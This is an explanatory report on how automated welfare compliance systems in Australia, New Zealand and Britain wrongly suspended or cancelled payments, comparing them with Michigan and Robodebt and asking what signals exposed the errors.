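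DEWR publishes its compliance figures every quarter. The Antipoverty Centre, a campaign group run by welfare recipients, collated them to produce the best-known larger total. Kelly (2025), in *Centrelink threatening payment suspensions at rate of five a minute*, reports that total as 2,683,605 suspension actions. At a little over five a minute, that many actions would take about a year.

Not all of these actions stopped a payment. Kelly describes them as notices, and many people presumably responded within the five days. The Antipoverty Centre's *Second damning report in two weeks exposes government's wilful negligence* counts nearly 350,000 suspensions in the first quarter of 2025, or about 1.4 million a year if that quarter was typical. These suspensions affected more than 280,000 of the roughly 800,000 people who had to meet requirements that quarter. ACOSS (2025), the national body for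 Australian welfare charities, gives almost 240,000 people a quarter, but only for Workforce Australia, the government's general employment service.

In three months, the system suspended payments to about a third of the people it covered. Either a large share of Australia's job seekers were neglecting their duties, or the system was suspending many people who had a good reason or had made a small mistake.

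### What officials learned when they asked

Services Australia's checks in the Penalty Zone give some idea of how many suspensions had an innocent explanation. Between April 2022 and July 2024, its officers investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported. After talking to the job seekers, they rejected about 4,900 (27%). Since the system suspends payments immediately in the Penalty Zone, these people would already have had their benefit stopped. Those who cleared the matter up before their next payday lost no money.

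The Ombudsman lists the officers' reasons for rejecting a failure, for nearly the same period.

| Reason | Share of rejected failures |
|---|---|
| A medical condition | 21% |
| Confusion about the task, such as turning up on the wrong date | 21% |
| A major personal crisis | 10% |
| Caring for relatives, bereavement or childcare | 9% |
| Other circumstances that made the failure unreasonable | 9% |
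| A provider's incorrect report, or unforeseeable transport problems | 8% |
| No failure, for example because the person had attended on time or nobody had notified them properly | 7% |
| Work, a job interview or another activity | 6% |
| Homelessness | 5% |
| Language, literacy or cultural problems, an unreasonable journey, drugs or alcohol | 4% |

The record was wrong in at most 15% of these cases. In most of the others, the person had missed the task but had an acceptable reason, such as being at work or in a job interview. More accurate attendance data would therefore have prevented only a small share of the false flags, because usually only the job seeker could supply the missing fact.

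The 27% measures errors among people who had already collected at least five demerits, so it can't be applied to all suspensions. People who miss a single appointment may be more likely or less likely to have a good excuse. But the case against many people in the Penalty Zone was weak from the start. DEWR reviewed the records of people about to enter it and removed 17% of the events that had led to their entry. In the third quarter of 2024, Services Australia found that 51% of the people it assessed before entry could not meet the requirements their providers had set. In about 60% of those cases, the main reason was information the person had not disclosed before.

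The Ombudsman reviewed recordings of the telephone interviews and concluded that the result depended most on how well job seekers argued their own case and how much they were willing to reveal to a stranger. The providers' notes often contained too little detail to help. Officers did listen to the explanations and dropped more than a quarter of the cases, so the interviews were a real check, but they took place after the payment had stopped.

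### Cancellations after "must" became "may"

Until April 2022, Australian law required Services Australia to cut or cancel the payment of anyone in the Penalty Zone who had persistently failed to do their tasks and had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an officer who rejected someone's excuse also had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate. The government's explanation of the bill gave the example of a person who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

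Nobody changed the computer system, and officers went on asking whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse. If they decided not, they recorded the failure, and the system cancelled the payment at once. Neither the officer nor the software assessed whether to cancel it, so the human check covered only one of the two decisions the law required.

DEWR told the Ombudsman that it had only wanted the law to reflect existing practice. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers knew the cancellations were automatic, and the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording required. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" while the bill was in draft, and called a meeting about it "critically important", but accepted DEWR's assurance that its processes would stay the same.

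Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. The department received draft legal advice in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations on 4 July. By then it had made 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people, some of them twice. The Ombudsman thought the department should have acted well before July, because once it had the draft advice, it was leaving job seekers to bear the risk that the cancellations were unlawful.

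Another 45 people lost their payments automatically after the pause. Their cases came under a different section of the law, which cancels a payment if the person doesn't get back in touch within four weeks of being told to. DEWR did not pause those cancellations until 24 September.

The 964 people are far fewer than the tens of thousands penalised in Michigan or Telangana. But 46% of them were Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander people, who made up an average of 16% of those using providers, and 24% had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or a brain impairment. An officer with discretion might well have shown these people leniency, although nobody can say how often.

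The same change in the law covered the smaller penalties of one or two weeks' benefit. Officers upheld about 13,300 of the 18,170 failures they investigated, and only 985 of those upheld led to the unlawful cancellations. Most of the other roughly 12,000 would have led to a reduced payment. DEWR told the Ombudsman that it hadn't changed its processes after the amendment, so many of these reductions probably have the same legal flaw. The department did not pause the reductions until March 2025, and the Ombudsman's two reports deal with the cancellations.

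### The four-week rule and the money paid back

The four-week rule may have produced many more unlawful cancellations than the change from "must" to "may". Because of a computer fault, the system counted the 28 days from the date it notified someone of a failure instead of the date it told them to get back in touch, which gave them about two days too few. According to DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework*, cancellations between December 2020 and December 2025 generally came too early for this reason.

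The Ombudsman's second report cites a Guardian article whose headline puts the number of people with illegally cancelled payments at more than 300,000. The Ombudsman did not endorse that total, and it wouldn't show how many people the fault harmed, because many job seekers stop replying when they have found work and no longer need the benefit. The system would lawfully have cancelled their payments two days later anyway. The fault harmed people who would have replied in those two days and people who had been unable to reply at all. The computer could not distinguish someone who had started a job from someone who was in hospital, since neither had been in touch.

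DEWR had found other faults in the system. Two kept 1,165 job seekers in the Penalty Zone too long. The department identified the first in April 2020 but did not release repairs until August and September 2023, and the repairs caused a new fault that wrongly applied 99 penalties to 73 people. Another fault, dating from 2018, had put 88 people into the Penalty Zone before anyone had finished assessing them. The consultancy Deloitte reviewed the system in June 2025 and said it could not vouch for the integrity of the system's decisions.

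By 1 December 2025 the government had paid A$872,963.80 to 604 of the 964 people. The average payment was about A$1,445, close to four weeks of the basic benefit for a job seeker with a partner, which left almost nothing for late rent or loan interest. People had to claim compensation for such losses separately.

DEWR had decided to compensate only people whose payments an officer following the law would not have cancelled, because the compensation scheme covers actual harm. This has some logic, since a person who would have lost the payment anyway is no worse off for the lack of an officer's decision. But the department has to guess what Services Australia's officers would have decided up to three years earlier. The Ombudsman found the approach unfair because every cancellation was unlawful and job seekers had to find old documents to correct the agencies' mistake.

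DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025) accepted the recommendations that concerned the department. One, shared with Services Australia, was to review immediate suspensions in the Penalty Zone and ideally give people five days to respond first. In DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), published on 17 December, the government promised that a person would consider a job seeker's circumstances before any decision to reduce or cancel a payment. It also promised compensation for a wider group of unlawful cancellations, with priority for those most likely to have suffered harm. The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) reports A$44 million in new funding, most of it for human decision-makers.

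DEWR said in the same update that reductions and cancellations would not resume until it could show that the process was lawful. It made no such promise about suspensions, which affect many times more people.

### New Zealand's annual checks

New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (MSD) began new annual checks in March 2026. About 330,000 people a year now have to confirm details such as their income, relationships and housing costs, or the ministry stops their payments. Those checked include people with disabilities, people who get help with rent, and some pensioners.

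MSD designed the stops to be automatic. *Mandatory Reviews*, a 2025 planning document, sets out what happens after the ministry gives someone at least 20 working days' notice. If the person confirms that nothing has changed, the payment continues automatically. If the person does not respond, it "Automatically stops at review date". Staff are involved only if the person reports a change or says they need more time, in which case staff can allow up to 20 more working days or exempt the person from the check.

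The plan has no separate outcome for someone who reported a change on time but whose form is still waiting for staff. Thousands of people ended up in this position.

New Zealand had stopped payments over missing forms before. MSD's *Policies or processes in place or the confirmation of circumstances form* (2024) describes an earlier process in which the computer sent some clients a form 25 working days before a review, and the ministry suspended their benefit if they didn't return it. In May 2025, a claimant asked how many people had needed food grants because the ministry suspended their support even though they had returned their forms on time (Dorward, 2025, *Benefit review dates and suspended support when forms returned on time*). One claimant's question doesn't show how common the problem was, but it gave the ministry some warning before the checks became compulsory for many more people.

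### A mistake in the law

In September 2026 the ministry published a review of two separate failures. One concerned the Winter Energy Payment, which helps people heat their homes. The ministry had meant pensioners and veterans to keep this payment even if they did not complete the annual check. But when it prepared the new law, it assumed the payment would be unaffected and left out the clause needed to exempt it. The computer then stopped the payment, as the law allowed.

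MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) gives the number of people affected as 16,270, up from an earlier count of 14,862. The Otago Daily Times has 16,720, almost certainly a transposition of two digits. Waatea News' *MSD knew within two days* gives the ministry's figure and reports that the largest back payments were NZ$301.06 for an individual and NZ$468.21 for a household with a dependent child.

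Unlike Australia's computer system, which operated unlawfully because nobody had updated it, New Zealand's correctly applied a law whose effect nobody had intended. A human check of each case might not have helped these pensioners, because finding the problem required comparing the law with the policy behind it, and a person deciding an individual case would have had little reason to do that. When clients and staff asked about the payment, the ministry told them, correctly, that the system was working as the legislation required, and three months passed before the question reached senior leaders.

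### A backlog in the ministry's office

The other failure involved people who had replied. The ministry had expected about a third of them to report a change in their circumstances, but around 80% did. If everyone had replied to the 137,000 checks carried out by September, there would have been about 110,000 changes to process instead of the expected 46,000 or so. Only 46% of the replies came online, and staff had to process the paper ones by hand.

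Ministry staff fell behind, and payments stopped before anyone had dealt with the forms. Automatic emails warning people that their payments were about to stop led many to contact the ministry, which added to the staff's work. At the same time, a software update disrupted the emails that told clients they had a letter waiting online, so some may not have known that they had to reply.

The ministry found that the backlog had stopped the main benefit of 2,460 people, who received an average of NZ$390 each in back payments. It had also stopped extra help, such as housing or disability allowances, for 11,990 people, who received an average of NZ$140. These groups overlap, so adding them counts some people twice. The Otago Daily Times added both figures to the winter payments to reach a total of more than 30,000 wrongly suspended payments. Some people got their money back before their next payday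 and lost nothing.

The high number of changes supports the ministry's case for annual checks. If 80% of those who replied had something to report, its records were badly out of date, and some people may have been receiving too little. The ministry hasn't said how many changes altered the amount someone was due. But it could check records every year without stopping payments while completed forms wait for staff. It could have kept paying anyone whose form had arrived and recovered any overpayment later, which would have cost little because the forms waited only weeks or months.

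The ministry cleared the backlog in mid-August, apologised and paid what it owed, but the law didn't allow it to pay compensation. Late that month it still could not say how many people had lost benefits, because the information was in individual files, according to a report by the public broadcaster RNZ in the Otago Daily Times. Ministry staff eventually checked about 51,000 files by hand to find out whose payments the delays had stopped.

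## British Child Benefit: a check removed between the pilot and the rollout

HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, and may hear nothing from a claimant between a child's birth and 16th birthday. The benefit is generally only for people who live in the UK, so HMRC depends on parents to report a move abroad. An absence of more than eight weeks normally ends entitlement, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*.

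HMRC originally estimated that it lost between £10 million and £30 million a year to people who kept claiming after leaving the UK. It decided to look for likely emigrants in travel records held by the Home Office, the interior ministry, and to question only them. It could instead have asked every family to confirm its residence from time to time, as New Zealand now does. HMRC knew that its approach would flag some eligible parents, but it expected them to face only a "small additional administrational burden".

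### What the travel records could show

Airlines, ferry companies and Channel Tunnel rail services send passengers' details to the Home Office before departure. These details show who planned to travel, including some who never went. Britain doesn't collect border control data when people leave, and its arrival records were not on the systems the Home Office used to share data. In effect, an outward flight with no recorded return for at least 12 weeks marked a parent as a possible emigrant. The Home Office told HMRC that the data could not prove where someone lived and were only a starting point for enquiries.

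Someone who booked a trip but never flew out could appear to have emigrated, because the records showed no flight home. *'Deeply troubling'*, a report by The Detail, the news site that first exposed the problem, describes a woman who had supposedly gone to Norway and never come back. She had booked the trip for a wedding that did not take place, and never went. Another woman was in intensive care with sepsis when she was meant to fly, and a third turned back at the departure gate because her child had a seizure.

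HMRC used only flight data in the pilot and the first rollout, so anyone who flew out and came home by ferry or train could also appear to have stayed abroad. Some families in Northern Ireland flew from Belfast, returned to Dublin and crossed the open land border, so the Home Office had a record only of their departure.

HMRC's chief executive told Parliament's Treasury Committee that 744 of the 826 Northern Ireland claimants flagged in the first rollout (90%) were eligible (Marks, 2026). Those 744 made up only about 5% of all the eligible families whose payments HMRC stopped.

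Some records belonged to the wrong person or had no obvious explanation. HMRC claimed that Tina Pearson, a single parent in east Yorkshire, had moved to Spain, but she had no passport and had never been there. Adding ferry and rail journeys to the data would not have helped her. She thought HMRC's letter was a scam and ignored it until her money didn't arrive. HMRC restored her payments a week after she made contact.

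### The 2024 pilot

The Digital Economy Act, which allowed the two departments to share the data, required them to run a pilot first. HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and got back 4,262 matches. It removed 79 of these for simple reasons, such as the claimant having died or working abroad for the British government.

Experienced compliance staff then searched Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and tax, for signs that the other 4,183 people had worked in the UK during or after the supposed absence. Staff had to judge what the records showed, since a payment might be a pension, which people can draw from anywhere, and someone on an international company's payroll might be working in another country. They removed 527 people, and HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656.

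HMRC stopped payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, both during the pilot and afterwards. It then asked for proof of residence and ended the benefit of anyone who didn't reply. At first it also invited claimants to telephone interviews, but few attended and it stopped offering them.

HMRC found 2,245 of the 3,656 claimants (61%) ineligible, compared with about half in its other Child Benefit enquiries. It took the higher rate as support for suspending payments immediately. But the other 1,411 families were eligible, and they lost their payments for a time even though staff had checked the payroll records first. Staff can't use those records to confirm the eligibility of a parent who is self-employed or has no paid work.

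Default findings also account for part of the 61%. Claimants later appealed and overturned about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. The National Audit Office seems to have counted those people as eligible, but others wrongly found ineligible may never have appealed.

HMRC estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrong payments. It predicted that the full programme would save about £14 for every £1 it cost. The government usually expects at least £3 from work of this kind.

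### Why HMRC dropped the payroll check

For the rollout, HMRC planned to use staff with compliance experience from tax credits, a set of payments that closed in April 2025. They weren't free in time, so HMRC used temporary staff. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the enquiry, long after the Child Benefit payments would have stopped.

At a workshop in May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy staff decided to remove the check. HMRC told the National Audit Office that these staff had felt empowered to make the decision at their level. No single senior official was responsible for the project, and HMRC's internal auditors later found that nobody had formally assessed the risks of removing the check.

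A cross-government board, led by the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, still had to consider whether the data sharing should continue on a larger scale. HMRC sent the board its proposal in June, a month after the workshop, along with the pilot results. It did not mention that it had already decided to drop the check, and the board recommended the rollout on the evidence of a pilot that had included it. HMRC regarded the check as an internal matter outside the board's remit, which did mainly cover the sharing of data rather than what HMRC did with the matches. The board said afterwards that it would expect to hear about a major change.

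The Treasury gave Parliament a less specific explanation. In *Child Benefit* (2025), a written answer to an MP, it said HMRC had left the check out "to streamline the process" and intended to look at employment during the enquiry. Both accounts can be true, but only the first makes clear that HMRC went ahead without the staff its plan depended on.

Temporary staff proved able to do a simpler version of the check. HMRC brought the check back on 29 October, trained the new staff to do it, and had applied it to every open case by 14 November. If it had done this in August, thousands of families would have kept their money.

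### The first rollout

The Home Office returned 40,537 matches. Between August and October 2025 HMRC stopped the payments of 23,794 claimants, more than 5,000 of them in the peak week. HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October and put off more than 14,000 cases that it had not yet started.

In one unplanned change from the pilot, the Home Office searched five years of travel records instead of 12 months. The share of claimants matched was about the same as in the pilot, so HMRC did not notice until after the rollout had begun. The longer search picked up old journeys that had little to do with current claims, and HMRC questioned some parents about absences that had ended before their child was born.

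HMRC had also rewritten the letter for people who had apparently travelled to the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Some families who move there can keep Child Benefit under the agreement on Britain's withdrawal from the EU, and the pilot had shown that HMRC needed more information to identify them. The new letter was 14 pages long, compared with six for other claimants, and asked 73 questions about the claimant, the children and the claimant's partner. HMRC hadn't tested the longer letter or asked its customer service specialists to help with it. It believes most claimants received the longer letter, but could not extract the number from its data.

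HMRC asked for four kinds of evidence of residence: tickets for the return journey, a letter from the child's school, bank statements and a summary from the family doctor. One woman had no return journey to document because she was in intensive care and missed her flight.

At 2026-27 rates, a family with two children gets £44.95 a week, so eight weeks without payment would leave it about £360 short. HMRC backdated payments to people it found eligible, but it couldn't tell the auditor how long they had waited on average. It had settled 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, when roughly 1,000 eligible families were still waiting.

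### Pilot and rollout compared

The National Audit Office compared the two stages by counting every match that HMRC investigated, including those that staff cleared from payroll records.

| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Found eligible during the enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
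| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%), before any suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
| Still open | None | 628 (3%) |

The two groups of cleared claimants total 46% for the pilot and 59% for the rollout. Comparing the pilot's 61% with the rollout's 38% would exaggerate the decline, because the 61% covers only the enquiries HMRC opened.

Even when calculated on the same base, the rates for the two stages reflect different standards of proof. From late October, HMRC let claimants confirm by phone that they lived in the UK, without sending documents. HMRC attributes the lower rate of ineligible claims to this change, and the auditor agreed that it had probably made eligibility easier to prove. As a result, some people who had moved abroad may have kept their benefit.

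Telephone calls can't explain why the payroll check cleared 22% of the matches in the rollout but only 13% in the pilot. HMRC said the simplified check was less rigorous and tended to favour the claimant, which may account for some of the increase. The five-year search may also have produced weaker matches. The published figures don't separate these effects, so it is unclear how much of the fall from 54% to 38% came from worse flags and how much from easier tests.

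The figures give a rough idea of the harm done by removing the check. It would have spared most of the 5,327 families whom payroll records later cleared, although the stricter version used in the pilot might have left some of them under suspicion. Most of the other 8,829 families would probably have lost their payments anyway. They needed a chance to reply before HMRC stopped the money, which the pilot hadn't offered either.

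### Counting the families

In its press notice, the National Audit Office reported that HMRC had suspended the payments of "over 8000" eligible claimants. This figure covers the 8,829 people HMRC found eligible during its enquiries, but leaves out 5,327 others whose payments it had also suspended, then restored after checking payroll records. The two groups total 14,156 people.

The total is more reliable than the count for either group. In *Child Benefit*, a Treasury minister's answer to an MP, Tomlinson (2026) stated that HMRC could not completely separate the people cleared by payroll records from those who had sent evidence themselves. For example, someone in steady employment might have telephoned before staff checked the payroll records.

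The 13,700 reported in the press is an earlier count of the same total. The Detail took it from a letter Marks sent to the committee in March 2026, and it matches HMRC's count for February. The count had reached 14,100 by April and was about 14,400 on 27 July, with 9,300 claimants found ineligible and about 100 cases open. Part of the increase came from people who asked HMRC to reconsider and had the decision against them reversed.

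A minister told Parliament that HMRC had confirmed 14,994 claimants as eligible by the end of November, but HMRC's revised monthly figures show 10,800 in November. In January, HMRC reported about 17,000 reinstated payments, while the revised figures show 13,100 eligible claimants that month. In his March letter, which The Detail quoted, Marks wrote that HMRC had underestimated how well the exercise was working.

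Around the time of the 14,994 figure, The Detail reported that HMRC had found only 4.3% of the claimants to be claiming wrongly. It was too early to judge, because HMRC did not close most of the ineligible cases until January and February, presumably after waiting for replies that never came. The final share was still well below the 64% predicted in an internal HMRC document.

### Did a person decide?

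HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making to open enquiries, stop payments or end anyone's entitlement. Staff first removed 2,077 matches, for example where the claimant had died, and then suspended each payment manually, following guidance. Before making a final decision, they read the evidence that parents sent. Michigan's software, by contrast, had issued fraud findings by itself.

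Andrew Snowden, a Conservative MP, complained in The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands without Child* that families had been "forced to prove their innocence". The Treasury Committee called HMRC's approach "cavalier", as reported in the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*, and its chair described dropping the checks as a "costly error".

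HMRC's account is probably accurate, but it doesn't answer this objection. The person who suspended Pearson's benefit had a travel record indicating that Pearson was in Spain, and HMRC had not looked for evidence against it. HMRC said staff took circumstances into account, such as when claimants asked for more time. But claimants couldn't ask for more time until they received the letter, which HMRC sent when it stopped the payment.

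The suspensions therefore received only nominal review, because nobody had checked whether the claimant lived in the UK. The later decision on entitlement was a real check for parents who replied, because staff weighed what they sent, but a default finding for those who never did.

### The process since March 2026

HMRC started again in March 2026 and restored the payroll check as the first step. It now writes to people before stopping any money and gives them a month to answer. If they don't, it suspends the payment and allows another month before deciding whether to end the benefit. Most eligible families should now lose nothing if they receive the letter and answer it.

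The Home Office has added ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys to the data. HMRC no longer pursues Northern Ireland residents who travelled to Ireland, and it removes cases where the child was born after the absence. It also checks its own records for people who remain entitled under an international agreement.

The first form now has 15 questions, and HMRC sends the long one only to people whose answers suggest that the withdrawal agreement may cover them. HMRC no longer asks for letters from schools and doctors. Parents must still provide bank statements and travel documents, but since April they have been able to send them online.

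Advice groups told HMRC that a month was short, since its letters can take weeks to arrive. One adviser asked HMRC to ask parents plainly whether they had travelled at all, according to The Detail. The new form lets people declare that they did not travel as planned, but they still have to prove where they live.

HMRC opened 50 enquiries a week at first and 100 a week from the second half of April. A separate team checked the handling of every case, and staff called claimants to ask whether they had understood the letters. By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries, so it must have raised the weekly number well above 100 by then. It has since made the exercise part of its normal work.

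Marks reported that almost half of the 650 or so cases closed by that date were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. He took this as evidence that the exercise still finds many wrong claims. The figure also means that just over half of the closed cases concerned eligible people, even after the new checks at the start.

The proportion found ineligible will probably rise, because HMRC had closed only about 16% of the new cases, and eligible people tend to be cleared first. In the first rollout, 8% of the cases closed by December were ineligible, and 41% of those closed by February. If the new cases follow the same pattern, well over half may turn out to be ineligible. Some of those will again be people who didn't answer, which is no better evidence of ineligibility than it was in the pilot.

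### The £60 million

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. It had expected to save about £128 million in the first year, assuming it would find 20,475 ineligible claims. It had found around 9,500 when it made the £60 million estimate, so the saving comes to about £6,300 a claim. That is more than two and a half years of benefit for a family with two children. The estimate therefore probably includes payments that HMRC would otherwise have kept making for years, and it depends on how long people would have kept claiming.

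It is also a gross figure. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls from claimants in the first rollout, and it has yet to publish a revised cost that includes correcting its mistakes. Compensation added very little, with £3,200 paid to 51 people by April 2026, or about £63 each. HMRC has cited the low total as a sign of how claimants fared, but it paid only people who could show financial loss or distress, and many families may not have thought a few weeks' benefit was worth a claim.

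The government had expected the programme to save about £350 million over five years. Marks now expects less, and HMRC is working with the Home Office on ways to make up some of the difference. One proposal is to search further back in the travel records, as the first rollout did by accident. This time HMRC plans to exclude absences that ended before the claim began, and to avoid investigating anyone twice on the same suspicion.

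## Why the errors went on, and what exposed them

HMRC suspended payments on weak evidence for about three months, while Robodebt raised debts from averaged income for more than four years. Robodebt lasted longer partly because the people affected found out later. A parent whose Child Benefit stops will notice when the next payment doesn't arrive and call, but someone with a false debt from five years ago may learn of it only when a tax refund goes missing. Until then the agency hears nothing and can assume that the person accepts the debt.

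The table gives the length of each error and the signal that ended it or at least forced a change.

| Case | How long the error ran | What stopped or changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 22 months, to August 2015 | Staff told the director that the system was finding too much fraud |
| Australia (Robodebt) | More than four years, to November 2019 | A court challenge |
| Australia (job seekers' cancellations) | 27 months, to July 2024 | Outside lawyers who were advising on something else |
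| Telangana | At least six years from 2016 | A Supreme Court order to recheck cancelled cards, though the state kept the system |
| South Africa | More than two years under the 2022 rules | A High Court ruling |
| Britain | About three months, to October 2025 | Calls from claimants, MPs and press reports |
| New Zealand (winter payments) | At least 15 weeks, to August 2026 | Repeated questions from staff and clients |
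| Moscow | About two months in 2020 | Complaints, which led the city to cancel 468 night-time fines |
| California | Several weeks around the start of 2021 | Claimants who proved their identity |

The Australian error lasted 27 months, even though the job seekers knew at once that their payments had stopped. They could not tell that no officer had decided whether to cancel the payments. Complaints rarely reveal that a process is missing a step, even when they reveal a wrong result.

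### Appeals

Michigan's Auditor General found that judges had affirmed only 8% of the unemployment agency's fraud findings that came before them, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). They affirmed 21% of the agency's other decisions. Appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, four months before the agency turned off the automatic findings.

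Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) turns the 8% into a "92% error rate". This overstates the errors, because the 92% includes cases that judges modified, dismissed or sent back to the agency, and some of those people may have committed fraud. The low figure for ordinary disputes also suggests that many appeals end without a judge affirming anything. But managers should have seen from the gap between 8% and 21% that something was wrong with the fraud findings in particular.

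The same appeals could have made the system look almost faultless. People appealed against only about 7% of findings, so if 92% of those appeals succeeded, they overturned 6.7% of all findings. The agency later reversed about 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed against. A manager who divided successful appeals by all findings would therefore have calculated an error rate about a tenth of the real one.

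Few people appealed, partly because the agency's notices were inadequate. According to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016), a second audit, in April 2016, found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better and gather more information before finding fraud. Open Minds reports that the audit also found the agency had not given people proper notice in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. A summary of the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) states that most claimants learned of the fraud finding only after the appeal deadline. The judges were assuming at that stage that the claimants' allegations were true, so "most" is not a measured share.

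Some errors came to light through appeals, but years late. Hyon Pak and Michelle Davison won late appeals against findings the agency made around the start of 2015. Anyone counting errors in the summer of 2015 would have recorded them as not having disputed the accusation.

Others settled. The agency billed Kristen Mendyk $32,748 in 2014, and she later filed for bankruptcy. She accepted that she had reported the wrong wages but maintained that it was a mistake. But in April 2017 she signed a settlement admitting fraud and agreeing to pay $6,793.70, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*. Her case might have been fraud or a false flag, but because she signed an admission, a tally of disputed findings would count it in the agency's favour.

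Bankruptcy cases could have alerted the agency to the errors, since it sent many of the files to the state's lawyers to stop a court from cancelling the debt. But the staff who prepared the files only assembled the papers. They had no procedure for checking whether the fraud finding was valid, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

Even a successful appeal may not reach anyone who can change the rule. Steve Gray, the claimants' advocate, said in Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* that the agency often conceded at the hearing that it had no evidence of fraud. Deb Fragel, another advocate, told FOX 17 that people took time off work and travelled to hearings, only to learn that the case was over. These dismissals cleared individual claimants but did not change the logic trees.

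From 2017, tribunal members in Australia set aside debts because an average income did not prove what the person had earned in each fortnight. The department neither appealed these decisions nor applied them to other people's debts. The tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, so someone with an identical debt was unlikely to hear of them. An appeal would have led to a public ruling, possibly against the government. By accepting defeat in individual cases, the department could keep averaging incomes for more than two years.

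### Complaints and calls

The National Audit Office published weekly figures for HMRC's first Child Benefit rollout, which show when the warning became visible. The table covers the main part of the rollout. An open enquiry is a case that HMRC had started but not yet closed.

| Week starting (2025) | New enquiries | Open enquiries | Calls | Calls as a share of open enquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
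| 15 September | 1,438 | 3,038 | 132 | 4% |
| 22 September | 2,520 | 5,252 | 403 | 8% |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 8,668 | 1,131 | 13% |
| 6 October | 4,024 | 12,507 | 1,486 | 12% |
| 13 October | 4,599 | 16,850 | 2,156 | 13% |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 21,769 | 2,798 | 13% |
| 27 October | 743 | 20,004 | 3,205 | 16% |
| 3 November | 0 | 15,015 | 2,803 | 19% |

HMRC expected more calls as it opened more enquiries, so the rising total would not have worried anyone by itself. But the share of open cases that led to a call more than tripled in the two weeks to 29 September, then stayed near that level for a month.

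The final rise to 19% is less important than it looks, because the number of calls fell that week. The percentage rose because HMRC was closing cases even faster. HMRC had also started to let parents confirm by phone that they lived in the UK, so some of the calls helped to resolve cases.

If HMRC had stopped opening enquiries after the week of 29 September, about 14,200 of the 23,794 families would have kept their payments. More than 8,000 of those families were probably eligible, assuming the later cases resembled the rest. HMRC told the auditor that it realised around mid-October that it needed to act. The following week was its busiest, with 5,240 new enquiries, and it did not stop until the end of the month.

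No threshold for pausing would have worked perfectly. Calls had already reached 10% of open enquiries in the week of 11 August, when HMRC had opened fewer than 1,000 cases, then fell back to 5% in early September. Pausing at 10% would have prevented most of the harm, but a manager who looked into it and then saw the share fall could reasonably have carried on.

HMRC pointed out that complaints about Child Benefit had not increased, but that count covered all of the roughly 6.9 million families who receive it. The roughly 14,000 families whose payments HMRC wrongly suspended were 0.2% of them, too few to stand out even if many had complained formally. HMRC's only direct measure of how claimants in the rollout were faring was their calls.

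The agencies in Michigan and Australia had made it difficult to reach them by phone. This saved staff time, but the people who could have spotted a pattern heard from fewer of those affected.

### Staff warnings

Staff brought Michigan's automatic findings to an end, although an earlier warning seems to have had no effect. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against using the logic trees to find fraud, or at least wanted them changed to require solid evidence for a finding. He said his advice "went unheeded". He was a defendant when he testified, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan could not establish whether he had warned the director, her predecessor or both.

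Geskey and the head of the modernisation project also looked into a claim that the agency tended to treat every overpayment as fraud. The project head testified that they "did not find that to be the case". The agency's own logic trees should have made them doubt that conclusion, since a missed questionnaire was enough for a fraud finding. The director testified that she knew of no real problems with the system, only "a hiccup here or there". This is hard to reconcile with her decision to turn off the automatic findings after warnings from her staff.

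In September 2015, a month after the switch-off, a US Department of Labor official told the director that a computer could not make fraud determinations. She replied that her staff had spent "countless hours" reading the rules and found no such limit. In November the department formally found that the agency had broken federal rules. The agency kept to its view, and Geskey drafted its reply. The agency had evidently accepted that the system found too much fraud, but not that a person had to decide each case.

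In Australia, the Department of Social Services' own lawyers gave the legal warning in 2014, before the scheme started. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which investigates corruption in the federal government, published findings that partly explain how the proposal still reached a cabinet committee.

The commission found that one official had intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services in 2015, while they were helping to prepare the cabinet submission. Another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during his investigation in 2017. The commission classed both acts as serious corrupt conduct and cleared four other people whom the royal commission had referred to it.

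The investigation drew on thousands of documents and more than 40 witnesses, but the commission did not refer either official to prosecutors. It did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, partly because a criminal court could not use key admissions made during the investigation.

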